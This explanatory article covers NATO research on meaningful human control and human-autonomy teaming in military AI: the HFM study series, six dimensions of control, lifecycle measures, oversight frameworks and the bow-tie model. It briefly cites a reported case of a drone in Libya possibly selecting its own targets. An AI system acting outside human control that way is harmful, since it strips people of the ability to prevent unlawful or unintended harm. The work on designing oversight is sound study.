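# NATO research on meaningful human control and human-autonomy teaming

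## What are these NATO studies, and who carries them out?

Since the 2010s, researchers from NATO countries have run a series of joint studies on how people can keep control over military systems that use artificial intelligence, and how they can work alongside machines that act partly on their own. *Meaningful human control* means, roughly, that people can make informed choices in time to influence an AI-based system. In *human-autonomy teaming*, people and autonomous systems share a task and adjust to each other, whereas in older designs a person would have operated a tool. The studies belong to the Human Factors and Medicine (HFM) Panel, a committee of NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO), and researchers usually refer to them by number: HFM-247, HFM-322, and HFM-330.

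Some of the numbers refer to teams that worked together for years, and others to conferences that lasted a few days. When NATO publishes their conclusions, that does not mean the alliance has adopted them.

### How NATO organises research

NATO has organised scientific cooperation since 1952, when it set up an advisory group on aerospace research that later grew into the STO. The STO answers to the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's decision-making body of member governments. Its Chief Scientist has an office at NATO headquarters in Brussels, and its centre in La Spezia does maritime research for paying customers. The human control studies come from a separate and much looser part of the STO, the Collaborative Programme of Work, which has a support office in Paris. NATO STO's *Collaborative Programme of Work 2024* (2024) reports nearly 400 activities involving about 5,000 scientists,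 engineers and analysts from governments, companies and universities. Partner countries outside the alliance can also take part.

The idea for a study may come from a nation, a NATO body or an individual scientist. At least four nations must back it, and the responsible panel must then approve the proposal unanimously. Proposals for full studies then go to the Science and Technology Board, a body of senior national research officials. If the Board does not object within two weeks, it is considered to have agreed.

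The human control studies use four of the formats on offer:

- An exploratory team finds out whether a question deserves a bigger effort, and often drafts the proposal for one. Formally it does not count as an activity at all.
- A research task group is a multinational team that works on one problem, nominally for no more than three years, and publishes a technical report.
- A workshop brings together invited experts, generally no more than 30, for two or three days.
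- A symposium is an open conference of more than 100 people over three or four days, with talks and posters.

Workshops and symposia both lead to published proceedings. A proceedings paper gives its writers' views, whereas a task group report is written jointly by a team that has debated the text for years. Proceedings and reports carry the same kind of number on the cover, so a reader who sees "HFM-377" in a footnote can't tell from the number alone which kind of document it is.

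The nations fund the studies largely in kind, with ministries and institutes lending their people and laboratories. NATO's common funds pay to run the Paris office. For 2021, that office projected a budget of €6.37 million, including €3.65 million for staff and €1.26 million for the collaborative programme, according to NATO STO's *2021 Collaborative Programme of Work* (2021). The programme then had 298 activities, not counting exploratory teams, so NATO's money came to about €4,200 for each, too little to employ a researcher for long. An institute probably sends people to a task group because it, or its ministry, already wanted the work done.

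The HFM Panel's research on AI falls under its mission, which covers the "psychological and cognitive compatibility" of military personnel with their technology. The 2021 programme listed human-autonomy teaming among the panel's main interests, along with combat casualty care and chemical defence. The panel's 44 task groups in January 2021 also covered subjects far from AI, such as suicide prevention, cold-weather operations and the use of viruses to treat bacterial infections.

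### Advice, not policy

A report from one of these groups is advice from researchers, not NATO policy. Part of the STO's stated job is to give scientific advice to national and NATO decision makers. Member governments agree on NATO policy by consensus, as they did with NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021.

The nations vote unanimously to start an STO study. In the lifecycle that NATO STO sets out, the finished work is then published without governments voting on whether its conclusions are right. An HFM number alone therefore doesn't show that NATO requires operators to do something. Headlines such as GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026) make this mistake easy, although that article does credit a research task group.

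### Some vocabulary

*Automation* carries out a procedure fixed in advance, as when an autopilot holds the height and heading a pilot has chosen. *Autonomy* implies some freedom to decide what to do. A reconnaissance drone has some autonomy if it meets an unexpected radar and replans its route without asking anyone. *Human–Autonomy Teaming: A Review and Analysis of the Empirical Literature* reserves the term "autonomous agent" for machines that partly govern themselves, have a role of their own, and work interdependently with people towards a shared objective.

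Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, described researchers as only beginning to move from studying automation to studying human-autonomy teams, and the two are not yet clearly separated. For HFM-247, a group at NASA's Ames research centre reported an experiment in *Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task*. The experiment centred on software called the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, which the researchers also describe as "one piece of automation".

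A second set of terms describes a person's position relative to the machine's control loop, the cycle in which it senses, decides and acts. A naval scenario that van Diggelen (2019) showed to a NATO audience in *Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control* can illustrate these terms. Small craft are moving towards a warship. Some are probably fishing boats, one is fast and probably an attack craft, and there also seems to be a drone in the air. The crew has too much information and little time to assess it.

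Suppose a computer aims a ship's gun. With a human *in the loop*, the computer marks a boat as hostile, but the gun doesn't fire until an officer approves the shot. With a human *on the loop*, the gun fires by itself, but an officer watches and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, the computer selects a boat and fires, and nobody can intervene.

These labels describe only a person's role at the moment of action. An officer who has two seconds to approve a shot and no way to tell a fishing boat from an attacker is in the loop but controls almost nothing, which is called nominal human control. An officer who is out of the loop may still have decided the day before where at sea the gun could fire and at what targets.

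Two disciplines supply most of the methods. *Human factors research* studies how people perceive, decide and tire when they work with equipment. A typical military experiment would put radar operators in front of a crowded screen and count the new contacts they miss. *Human systems integration* applies this knowledge to procurement. A navy buying uncrewed boats, for example, would plan staffing, training and control consoles together with the hull and engine, to avoid finding out after delivery that it needs twice the staff.

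### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from outside human factors research. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons and the law, put it into circulation in 2013. It argued that people must have meaningful control over each attack, and that weapons which select and strike targets without such control should be illegal. Governments began discussing these weapons in Geneva in 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts took over the talks in 2017.

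Human control became a common reference point in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, especially for supporters of a ban. In September 2021, a month before the NATO workshop in Berlin, Austria hosted an online conference to feed into those talks. Acheson and Pytlak (2021) reported in *Austria's conference on autonomous weapons offers bold support for a ban* that speakers wanted human control to preserve human dignity and avoid legal and security harms.

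The phrase "meaningful human control" is useful in diplomacy because it is hard to oppose, and governments can endorse it while disagreeing about what it rules out. Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, based on NATO's press release on HFM-330, still described a broad consensus that such control is necessary and differing views on what it involves in practice.

Slides by van Diggelen, a researcher at the Dutch institute TNO, describe the two sides of the debate over autonomous weapons as it stood in 2019. One side argues that battle is too fast for human involvement, so armed forces need autonomous AI, and that machine ethics might even make war more humane. The other argues that people must control individual attacks, and that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee this. Neither side tells engineers what an officer on a warship should see, or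 how long the officer needs to look at it.

Human factors researchers thought they could help fill that gap. They had studied how people supervise machines for decades, including questions of attention, understanding and time to react. In a later summary of work with three colleagues, van Diggelen began with a 2021 UN report, which suggested that a drone in Libya's civil war may have chosen its own targets. He then discussed methods for analysing, designing and evaluating human control. The question was now how to build and check a system that people can control, rather than whether states should permit a weapon.

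Meaningful human control also came to cover more than weapons. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper in the proceedings of HFM-377, lists performance, resilience, safety, legality and ethical commitments as the usual reasons for involving people in military AI. The campaign against autonomous weapons had concentrated on the last two, but the others apply just as well to software that sorts intelligence reports or drafts a plan. *Human in the loop Considerations for Artificial Intelligence C2* (2020), from NATO's centre of expertise on command and control (C2COE), similarly treated the level of human control as a design question for AI in command systems. The HFM groups therefore settled on the wording control over "AI-based systems".

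### The groups in order

The series began with drones, or "uninhabited vehicles" in the language of the time, and reached AI in general only around 2019.

- **HFM-170 (report 2012).** This task group asked how a single operator could supervise several uninhabited vehicles at once. Draper and van Breda (2012), in their *Introduction* to its report, from the US Air Force and TNO respectively, explain that the team developed and demonstrated interface designs, and that it built on an earlier group's review of human factors in uninhabited military vehicles (HFM-078). A related workshop, HFM-217, met in Prague on 8–10 May 2012, and its proceedings, NATO STO's *Supervisory Control of Multiple Uninhabited Systems* (2012), came out that December.
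- **HFM-247 (finished before 2021).** Here the question moved from supervision to teaming: how can people and autonomous systems share work and adjust to each other as a mission changes? The output was a summary report with contributions from national laboratories, among them the NASA chapter on flight planning.
- **HFM-300 (2018).** A symposium on human-autonomy teaming, in Portsmouth, England, which opened the subject to a wider group of researchers and produced a volume of proceedings.
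- **HFM-ET-178 (active in 2019).** An exploratory team on meaningful human control over AI-based systems. van Diggelen lists six institutes: the US Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA, TNO, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Germany's Fraunhofer and the Swedish defence research agency FOI. Sweden was then a partner country and not yet a NATO member.
- **HFM-322 (25–27 October 2021).** A workshop in Berlin on the characteristics of meaningful human control, the factors that influence it and how to design for it. Its output was a set of proceedings.
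- **HFM-377 (2024).** A symposium in Amsterdam on meaningful human control in information warfare. The proceedings go well beyond propaganda. One contribution, *Team Metrics* (2024), deals with measuring the performance of several people who control several drones together.
- **HFM-330 (report December 2025).** A task group that asked what meaningful human control requires of future AI-based systems, and how designers and armed forces could provide it. It worked for about four years, longer than the nominal limit, and published a technical report, which the STO announced on 14 January 2026.

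The STO has since published its 2026 programme (Tampere Universities, *NATO STO 2026 Challenges Universities to Rethink Their Role*). A successor to HFM-330 would need the same backing as its predecessors, starting with four willing nations.

The reports carry later dates than the work they describe. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* comes from the 2024 symposium and already draws on four years of work by HFM-330. Much of the thinking in a report dated December 2025 is therefore probably at least a year older.

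The same institutions also recur across the studies. The US Air Force and TNO were behind the drone work of 2012, both had people in the exploratory team of 2019, and van Diggelen of TNO has chaired several of the groups on human control. This gives the series a continuity that volunteer research often lacks. But agreement between an earlier and a later HFM report is weak evidence, because some of the same people may have written both.

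## What does meaningful human control mean in the NATO work?

The HFM-330 task group adopted a working description of human control so that researchers from several countries would have a common starting point. According to *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, people have control when they have "the ability to make informed choices in sufficient time to influence AI-based systems". They use that influence to bring about an effect they want or prevent one they don't, whether immediate or later.

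### The description, clause by clause

*Ability* means that people could influence the system, whether or not they do. An officer who watches a ship's gun work correctly without ever touching it may be in full control. The sentence also doesn't specify who these people are. They could be the operator, a commander ashore or the engineers who built the gun, so a system can be under human control even if its operator has very little control over it.

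An *informed choice* requires at least two options and some knowledge of the consequences of each. An officer with several options still can't make an informed choice if they can't tell a fishing boat from an attacker.

What counts as *sufficient time* depends on the decision. Ten seconds may be enough to stop a drone from straying over a border, but far too little to work out whether a small boat is hostile.

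*Influence* is a weaker word than "command" or "determine". Someone who has chosen the stretch of sea where the gun may fire has influenced the gun, even if software then picks the boat. People can easily agree with the description because it gives no minimum amount of influence, but that also makes it hard to apply to a borderline case.

The end of the sentence is about *effects* on the world, and the description never mentions law or morality. A commander who used a perfectly obedient system to shell a fishing fleet would have control in this sense. The description can help establish whether people were in a position to steer what happened, which matters when someone has to answer for it, but not whether the attack was permissible.

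### Six matters of degree

The description builds on the work of HFM-ET-178, the exploratory team that came before the task group. That team divided control into six dimensions and stressed that each is a matter of degree and can change during a mission. The examples below again use the warship with small boats approaching.

| Dimension | What varies | Example on the warship |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | How many of the available courses of action the user can really choose | The console offers "fire" and "ignore", though the ship could also turn away |
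| Ability to affect behaviour | How far the user can change what the system does, live or through limits set in advance | The officer can stop the gun, but can't take a single boat off its target list |
| Time | Whether the user has long enough to take in information, decide and act | The fast boat will arrive in 90 seconds |
| Understanding of the situation | How accurate the user's picture of events is | The officer doesn't know that a fishing fleet left port this morning |
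| Understanding of the system | How well the user knows the system's state, the quality of its information and the reasons for its advice | The software marked a boat as hostile because of its speed alone, and the screen doesn't show this |
| Ability to predict | How well the user can foresee what the system will do in different circumstances | Nobody on board knows how the software treats a boat that turns back |

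A person can predict what a system will do without understanding how it works, and vice versa. An operator with years of practice might predict a drone's behavior well without knowing how its software works. An engineer who knows the software in detail might still be surprised by what the drone does in fog.

The list has no rule for combining the dimensions, and a simple average would be misleading. An officer who understands the situation and the system very well and has plenty of time, but has no working stop button, would score well on most dimensions but couldn't control the gun. A score near zero on one dimension can cancel out the others, so combining the scores would be more like multiplying than adding them.

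Strength in one dimension can sometimes make up for a smaller shortfall in another. For example, an officer with a few extra minutes can use them to improve a poor picture. The dimensions also depend on each other in HFM-330's draft requirement for time, under which a trained person must have enough time to understand the situation and the system's state, predict what the system will do, make a decision and carry it out. A confusing display therefore uses up the operator's time as well as making the situation harder to understand.

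### When, by whom, and over what

HFM-330 also sorts control in three further ways: real-time or prior, single or distributed, and direct or indirect.

An officer who stops a warship's gun as it turns towards a fishing boat is using *real-time control*. Ruling out that stretch of sea the night before would have been *prior control*. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) draws the line between them at the moment when a moral problem arises. In real time, all the information about the context exists, but someone or something has to pass it on to the person deciding. Beforehand, people have more time for moral deliberation. The paper recommends making moral decisions as early as possible and keeping real-time control for last-minute adjustments. That seems sensible, but early decisions are also less informed, since nobody on the warship knows the night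 before which boats will turn up.

Sometimes people can't control a system in real time. An enemy may jam the radio, or a gun that defends a ship against missiles may have to fire faster than a person can react. There may be more drones than people to watch them, or more information than anyone can digest. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* concludes that prior or indirect control may then be the only feasible option. It adds that for this control to be meaningful, people have to allow in advance for the moral and legal problems the system could run into.

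One way to do this might be a kind of contract. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) considered whether people could authorise a system's future actions through an agreement made beforehand, called an advance control directive. Devitt, who was also a member of HFM-330, had in mind operations that run faster than real time and very slow ones, such as an underwater vehicle waiting on the seabed for months, longer than anyone can watch it attentively.

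*Single control* rests with one person, and *distributed control* with several. On a typical mission, a commander makes the plan, another officer briefs the soldiers, and the soldiers carry it out, so each has some control. Distributing control can strengthen it, because the soldiers may notice things the commander couldn't have known. But it can also leave a crucial task undone. If the commander assumes the soldiers will check for civilians, and the soldiers assume the commander already has, nobody checks.

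*Direct control* means acting on the system itself, for example when an officer corrects the gun's aim. *Indirect control* means changing the circumstances in which the system works. The captain might keep the ship away from fishing grounds, or a commander might decide that the situation is changing too quickly to use the gun at all. These decisions affect who might get hurt without changing the software.

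These distinctions can combine in different ways. If an admiral orders all armed robot boats to stay in port during the fishing season, one person is exercising prior, indirect control. The order could prevent more harm than an officer with a stop button.

### Meaningful, effective and nominal control

In a 2019 paper for a NATO workshop, Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory distinguished two reasons for wanting human control over military AI. They used *meaningful* human control for what law and ethics require, and *effective* human control for what makes the system perform well and achieve its military purpose.

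Often the same improvement serves both. A clearer screen helps an officer to spare fishing boats and to hit attackers. But the two can also conflict. Requiring a second officer to approve every shot at an incoming missile would add human deliberation, but the delay might let the missile hit the ship. A commander could also control a weapon very effectively and use it for an unlawful attack.

Boardman and Butcher's description of control, which came before HFM-330's, required timely and informed choices that lead to "the best possible operational outcomes". HFM-330 dropped the demand for the best outcome and added the prevention of unwanted effects, so a person who can only halt a system may still have some control. The task group also used "meaningful human control" as the name for the whole subject, including performance, so "meaningful" has a narrower sense in Boardman and Butcher's paper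 than in the later NATO work.

Some reasons for wanting human control have little to do with the operator. Van Diggelen (2024) cites a list of five purposes for control, including democratic consent and the stability of institutions. A better operator console could help with safety and precision, but it isn't evidence that the public has agreed to let its army use a weapon.

An officer with two seconds to approve a shot has only *nominal human control*. Control can also be nominal when the person lacks understanding or has no means to affect the system. An organisation may put someone in this position mainly because its policy requires a human. That person can then become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for a failure they couldn't have prevented, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

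Nominal control can be worse than an openly unsupervised system. A commander who would keep a weapon away from a town if nobody could stop it may allow it in because they believe an operator is checking every target. That operator may have only two seconds per target and approve them all. Adding a person is also the easiest way to comply with a rule that requires a human in the loop. The six dimensions help because they direct attention to what that person can know and do.

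### How other definitions compare

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published the best-known philosophical account of meaningful human control in 2018, and it sets two conditions. *Tracking* requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. *Tracing* requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and to recognise their own moral responsibility for it.

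Suppose a ship's gun reliably avoids firing near fishing boats because its designers and the navy wanted to spare civilians, and the captain who switched it on understood it and accepted responsibility. Both conditions could then be met even if nobody could intervene once the gun was running. On the NATO dimensions, the gun would rate poorly for real-time control, though the captain's earlier decisions would count as prior control.

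The philosophers focus on what the machine responds to, whereas the NATO groups focus on what people can know and do. A token supervisor doesn't satisfy tracking, because an officer who presses a button without looking doesn't make the gun any more sensitive to civilians. But tracking is hard to measure. An engineer can time how long an officer needs to read a screen, but would need a moral theory to list the relevant reasons. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues tried to address this problem by looking for properties that AI developers could act on.

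Governments use their own terms. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Control differs from judgement because it also depends on the machine. A commander can use good judgement in launching a missile and have no control over it a second later. The American wording is therefore compatible with prior control and doesn't commit the United States to keeping a person able to intervene.

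In a 2022 policy, the British Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". *Involvement* is a looser word than control, since an engineer who attends a design review is involved with a weapon but does not control it. The British wording does, however, cover a weapon's whole life, not just the moment of firing. The ministry accepted that the level of control will vary, but called the ability to exercise human judgement over outcomes essential.

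*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* collects terms from the debate on autonomous weapons, including five adjectives, such as "sufficient" and "substantive", and nine nouns, such as "supervision" and "agency". Pairing each adjective with each noun could form 45 different phrases.

### Is the term too vague for law?

This profusion supports a well-known objection that the concept is ambiguous and lacks a unifying theory, which makes it a poor tool for law or policy. The NATO researchers cite Kwik (2022), *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, for this objection, and several governments in the Geneva talks have raised the same concern. A ban has to separate permitted weapons from forbidden ones. If two states sign a treaty that requires meaningful human control, and each believes that its weapons already comply, the treaty may change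 nothing.

The problem extends beyond weapons and diplomacy. Calvert (2025), a transport researcher at Delft University of Technology, still found a "plethora" of seemingly diverging ways to put meaningful human control into practice, and proposed principles to align them.

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that people can understand the term whatever their technical knowledge, so it gives the international community a "common language for discussion". This is a fair argument for using the phrase to begin a negotiation, but a weaker one for writing it into a treaty.

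The six dimensions are a better answer, at least for engineers, because they describe control in degrees. A designer can choose between two consoles by comparing how well officers understand the situation with each, or how much time they have to act, without knowing exactly where meaningful control begins. Such comparisons can guide hundreds of design choices even if the legal question remains unsettled.

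Meaningful human control is a matter of degree, but whoever accepts or rejects the finished system needs a threshold. HFM-330 turned the dimensions into draft requirements that a buyer could put in a contract. One requires "sufficient time" and another a "sufficiently accurate" understanding of the situation. This wording keeps much of the vagueness of "meaningful", and each project has to set its own numbers. The paper that presents the drafts defines a requirement as something unambiguous and testable or measurable. By that standard, the drafts aren't requirements until someone has filled in the numbers.

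That is still progress, because an experiment can help to answer "how many seconds are sufficient for this task?" Lawyers are also used to words of degree. The law of armed conflict requires "feasible" precautions and forbids "excessive" harm to civilians, and states have built up practice around both terms. Kwik's objection is strong against a treaty that contains only the bare phrase, but much weaker against one that also lists what a person must be able to know and do, even if the list gives no numbers. The concept of nominal control may help too, because governments that can't agree on how much control is enough might still agree that two seconds and an unreadable screen are too little.

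### A robot in a tunnel

A scenario from the HFM-322 workshop in Berlin shows the uses and limits of the dimensions. An armed robot drives into a tunnel, and its operators lose contact with it at launch, so real-time control is impossible and only prior control remains. The maker claims that the robot is 99.95% accurate.

The commander has *freedom of choice* only before the launch, when they can send the robot, wait for better information or deal with the tunnel in some other way. *Ability to affect behaviour* depends on the limits that the team sets in advance, such as how far the robot may drive, how long its weapon stays active and what should make it stop. The team may have more *time* than on the warship, since it can deliberate for as long as the operation allows. After the launch, the commander and the team have no choice, influence or time to decide left.

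*Understanding of the situation* is much harder to achieve. The commander has to know who is in the tunnel now and who will be there when the robot arrives. If a family takes shelter inside ten minutes after the launch, nobody can tell the robot. Under HFM-330's draft requirements, people need a sufficiently accurate understanding of the likely future situation for any period in which a system acts without supervision.

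*Ability to predict* raises similar difficulties. Someone in the tunnel may surrender, lie wounded or pick up a weapon to move it out of the way. Before the robot leaves, the commander needs to know how it will respond in each case.

For *understanding of the system*, the commander has the maker's figure, but a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between missing a target and shooting a bystander. In a test with 2,000 people, only one of whom is the target, a robot that never identified anyone as the target would be right about the other 1,999 and score exactly 99.95%.

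The claim is more useful to the commander when restated as the chance of an error in a particular tunnel. For illustration, if the robot wrongly matches a bystander to its target 0.05% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match among *n* bystanders is 1 − 0.9995ⁿ. That is about 2.5% for 50 people and 9.5% for 200. The robot is therefore almost four times as likely to make a fatal mistake in the more crowded tunnel, although the figure in the brochure is the same.

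Real errors probably wouldn't be independent. Dust on the camera could affect every face the robot sees, and a brother of the target is more likely to be mistaken for him than a stranger is. The maker may also have tested the robot in good light. And if the target left before the launch, every match will be false, however accurate the robot is.

The mission may still be lawful. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argued that no rule of international humanitarian law requires a weapon itself to distinguish civilians from combatants. On this view, in many situations states may lawfully use weapons that select targets without direct human input, if they follow steps like those in NATO's targeting doctrine and people decide when and how to use the weapon under the conditions at the time. In the tunnel, those conditions can change after the last human decision.

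The six dimensions don't settle whether a 2.5% risk is acceptable either, but they do distinguish an informed choice from an uninformed one when two commanders send the same robot with the same settings. The informed commander knows that about 50 people are inside, has seen tests in dust and darkness, and has set a short time limit because the information will soon be out of date. The other has copied that time limit from an earlier mission and has only the maker's figure to go on.

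## How is control built in over a system's life?

The better-informed commander at the tunnel depended on other people's work. Engineers had given the robot a time limit that a commander could change, testers had driven it through dust and darkness, and someone had found out how many people were inside. If any of them had skipped their part, the commander couldn't have made up for it during the operation.

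The main result of the HFM-330 task group, as Nordic Defence Sector summarises it, is that meaningful human control belongs to a *socio-technical system*, meaning the people, machines, procedures and organisations that work together. It isn't a simple attribute that a machine has or lacks, and achieving it requires action at different phases of the system's life. The group found no universal solution.

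Many discussions of control focus on supervision by an operator on the loop. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* cites two arguments against relying on such supervision. Tsamados and Taddeo argue that it works poorly for the complex interactions between people and newer AI, especially foundation models, which developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. Umbrello argues that control over a system's design is stricter than control during its use, because an operator who can intervene may still not understand why the system behaves as it does.

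Umbrello is clearly right about functions that a console lacks, since an officer can't take one boat off a gun's target list if no engineer built that option. But design, like other decisions made in advance, can support the officer's judgement but not replace it.

### From policy to debrief

The HFM-330 report identifies 17 potential methods for securing control, which range from design guidelines to measures of situational awareness and organisational training. The group hopes they will be a basis for further research, so a buyer shouldn't assume they are proven.

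*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* draws on a draft of the report and gives a shorter list of ten broad kinds of measure: regulation, policy, system requirements, interface design, testing and certification, choice of training data, operating procedures, staff training, reassessment when systems are combined, and organisational culture. It also describes the task group's six-stage lifecycle. The warship's gun, whose details are invented, can illustrate what people do at each stage.

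**Law, policy and culture.** Politicians, officials and military leaders decide what kinds of system they will accept, and their decisions affect every later stage. They might decide, for example, that the gun may never fire at a crewed boat without an officer's approval. They often revise such rules, and a finished system may then need another review.

**Design and development.** This stage probably has the greatest effect on what people can later do. Human factors specialists start with a *task analysis*, breaking the defence of the ship into steps such as detecting a boat, identifying it, warning it and firing. They then work with engineers and users to allocate each step to a person, to software or to both, producing a table that the team revisits when a usability test goes badly. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van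 Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2024) proposes five reusable patterns for dividing work in this way. The project's risk assessment should also cover how people could lose their role in practice, for example because the software makes its recommendations too late for anyone to check them.

The buyer's engineers turn this work into requirements. One of HFM-330's draft requirements calls for a way to limit a system's effects, for instance by time, area or permitted behaviour. For the gun, a project might require that a trained officer can close off a stretch of sea within 20 seconds. That gives the buyer a contract clause and a way to test whether the manufacturer has met it, probably with real users in a simulator or at sea.

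**Testing and evaluation.** Testers normally check whether a system meets its requirements and complies with the law. HFM-330 recommends that they also formally assess the human role across all the intended uses and environments. One suitable method is *failure modes and effects analysis*, in which engineers list how each part of the system could fail, what would happen next and how anyone would notice. An entry for the gun might read "display freezes but still shows boats", in which case the officer would be approving shots at old positions. This gives the engineers a list of weaknesses to fix, or at least to warn the crew about.

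**Training, rehearsal and mission planning.** Much of the prior control happens at this stage, when commanders and planners fit a general-purpose system to one operation. Their work produces both written orders and software settings. Somebody has to check that the two match, because a gun still set to last week's coordinates could fire into a harbour that the new orders put off limits.

**Mission execution.** Commanders and operators work within those limits. They may also change how much the gun does by itself, for example by requiring an officer's approval for every shot once fishing boats appear.

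**Debrief.** After use, the crew and engineers review whether the gun worked as intended and whether people used it as intended. In a *critical incident analysis*, they reconstruct what each person knew and could do at each moment, including any moment when someone lost control but no harm resulted. They use the findings to improve the software, display or training. Debriefs matter most when a system is new, has moved to a different environment or has had its AI model retrained. Retraining can suddenly make an experienced officer's predictions of the system's behaviour wrong, so testers may have to repeat some of their work quickly during an operation.

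The stages form a cycle, and a change in law or in the enemy's behaviour can send the system back to any of them. The cycle has no retirement stage, which seems like a gap. A navy may keep a gun for decades, long after the engineers who understood its software have left. Someone then needs the authority to judge whether the crew can still control it well enough, and to retire it if they can't.

### Who can intervene, and when

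The people in these stages mostly work for different organisations and may never meet. Two diagrams try to show them together.

Britain submitted the first, known as the "sunrise" diagram, to the UN's Group of Governmental Experts in 2020. Its inner layer divides a weapon's life into six stages. The next layer gives examples of activities at each stage, and the outer one adds wider influences, such as regulation and standards. The diagram marks "touchpoints" where someone can exert control or make it possible for someone else to do so. This was useful in Geneva, where "human control" easily suggests one person pressing a button. But the diagram doesn't show how much influence people have at each touchpoint.

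Verdiesen and colleagues proposed the second framework, a grid with three layers of control and three periods. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* calls it perhaps the most comprehensive in the research literature and fills in the grid with examples, some of which appear below.

| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
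| Governance | Legal review of a new weapon; national AI policy | Rules of engagement; legal advice to commanders | Evaluation of whether the policy worked; sharing information with civil society |
| Socio-technical | Staff training; allocation of functions | Monitoring of compliance; records of who is accountable | Incident analysis; reports of failures and misuse |
| Technical | System requirements; review of training data | Limits for the mission; monitoring for unexpected behaviour | Use of collected data to retrain the model |

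A project team can check the grid for empty cells. For example, engineers might fill the bottom left with excellent tests of the gun while nobody has arranged to collect crews' reports after a mission. The team can apply the grid to one operation or to the gun's whole life, and can split a layer for more detail, such as by separating national law from NATO policy.

An organisation could document a control in each of the grid's nine cells and still have little influence over what the gun does. For example, the legal review may have covered an older version of the software, or the compliance monitor may have nobody to report to.

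### The bow-tie model

Neither diagram shows how a choice in one place affects people somewhere else, such as when a decision in a procurement office leads to a button missing on a ship. HFM-330's "holistic bow-tie model" is meant to show such connections. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer et al., 2024) builds the model in six steps. Six of the paper's ten co-authors were members of HFM-330.

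They start with a feedback loop. An agent, either a person or a machine, perceives a situation, acts on it and perceives the result. The agent controls the situation if it has enough influence to make it develop, or stay, as the agent prefers. This is stricter than HFM-330's working description, which sets no minimum amount of influence. An officer who can delay the gun by a second has some influence over it, but controls it in this sense only if that second is enough to get the outcome the officer prefers.

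The second step divides the loop into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, a scheme that the former fighter pilot John Boyd devised for combat. The step also separates a decision from its outcome. An officer's decision to fire or hold fire can be right or wrong, but often people can only tell which afterwards.

The third step adds more people. In a battle tank, the commander may use a separate sight to choose the next target for the gunner to shoot at. Each performs part of the loop, so they need a shared understanding of their goal.

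In the fourth step, a machine joins the team. The person and the machine each have their own loop, and these loops may run at different speeds and with different biases. A common workspace connects them. In an automated car, this might be a display and a steering wheel that let the driver and the software each sense what the other is doing. The human-machine pair is at the centre of the finished model.

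The fifth step gives the model its bow-tie shape. Safety engineers in the chemical industry draw a dangerous event as the knot of a bow tie, with its causes on the left and its consequences and ways to limit the damage on the right. They often use these diagrams to analyse accidents, but Flemisch and colleagues want designers to use the shape in advance as well, with any critical situation in the middle. Their reasoning comes from bifurcation theory, the mathematics of how a small change at certain points can push a system into completely different behaviour. The seconds before the gun fires might be such a point.

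The last step places the human-machine pair inside a "system of systems", such as a fleet with its aircraft and drones, and then inside organisations, societies and the Earth, with an extra box for space. Physical, cognitive, ethical and legal dimensions apply to every layer.

Some links between the layers operate in real time. Officials in the White House Situation Room had a live connection to the raid on Osama bin Laden, so the president could have stopped it midway. Other links take years. Governments and armed forces write rules of engagement, instructors teach them to soldiers or engineers build them into software, and a court may examine the result after a death.

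A designer can use the model to work backwards from a possible disaster. If the fast boat, 90 seconds away, is at the knot, the officer might mistake a fishing boat for the attacker because the display didn't show why the software had marked it as hostile. Perhaps the manufacturer left this out because the contract didn't require it, and the contract didn't require it because no serving officer had helped to write it. The cheapest remedy may therefore be to invite two officers to a meeting several years earlier. On the model's right-hand side, the designer may notice that the gun's log records each shot but not what was on the screen, so an inquiry couldn't establish what the officer had known.

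The model doesn't determine which outcomes are good. Flemisch and colleagues say that this depends on the controlling agent and that stakeholders may disagree. For example, a navy may accept a small risk to fishing boats that the fishing crews would not accept. The model also doesn't quantify the links. According to the chapter, nobody can yet describe the turning points of a socio-technical system quantitatively, so a navy can't use the diagram to decide whether to spend its next million euros on a better display or on more training.

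It is also not obvious where the analysis should stop. The chapter considers stopping at the scale beyond which the analysts expect no substantial effects, but then recommends including the Earth and space anyway. Those outer layers will rarely change a decision for someone designing a gun console. Organisation and society matter much more, because they determine who writes the requirements, who trains the crew and who investigates a mistake.

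### Training, roles and the freedom to refuse

One of HFM-330's draft requirements is that everyone involved in fielding or operating the system must have a suitable training environment in which to learn how it behaves, what it can do and where it fails, under the conditions they can reasonably expect. This includes the commander who decides whether to use the gun. Instructors would probably need a simulator that can reproduce the software's mistakes, because a crew that has only seen the gun work correctly cannot learn to predict its errors.

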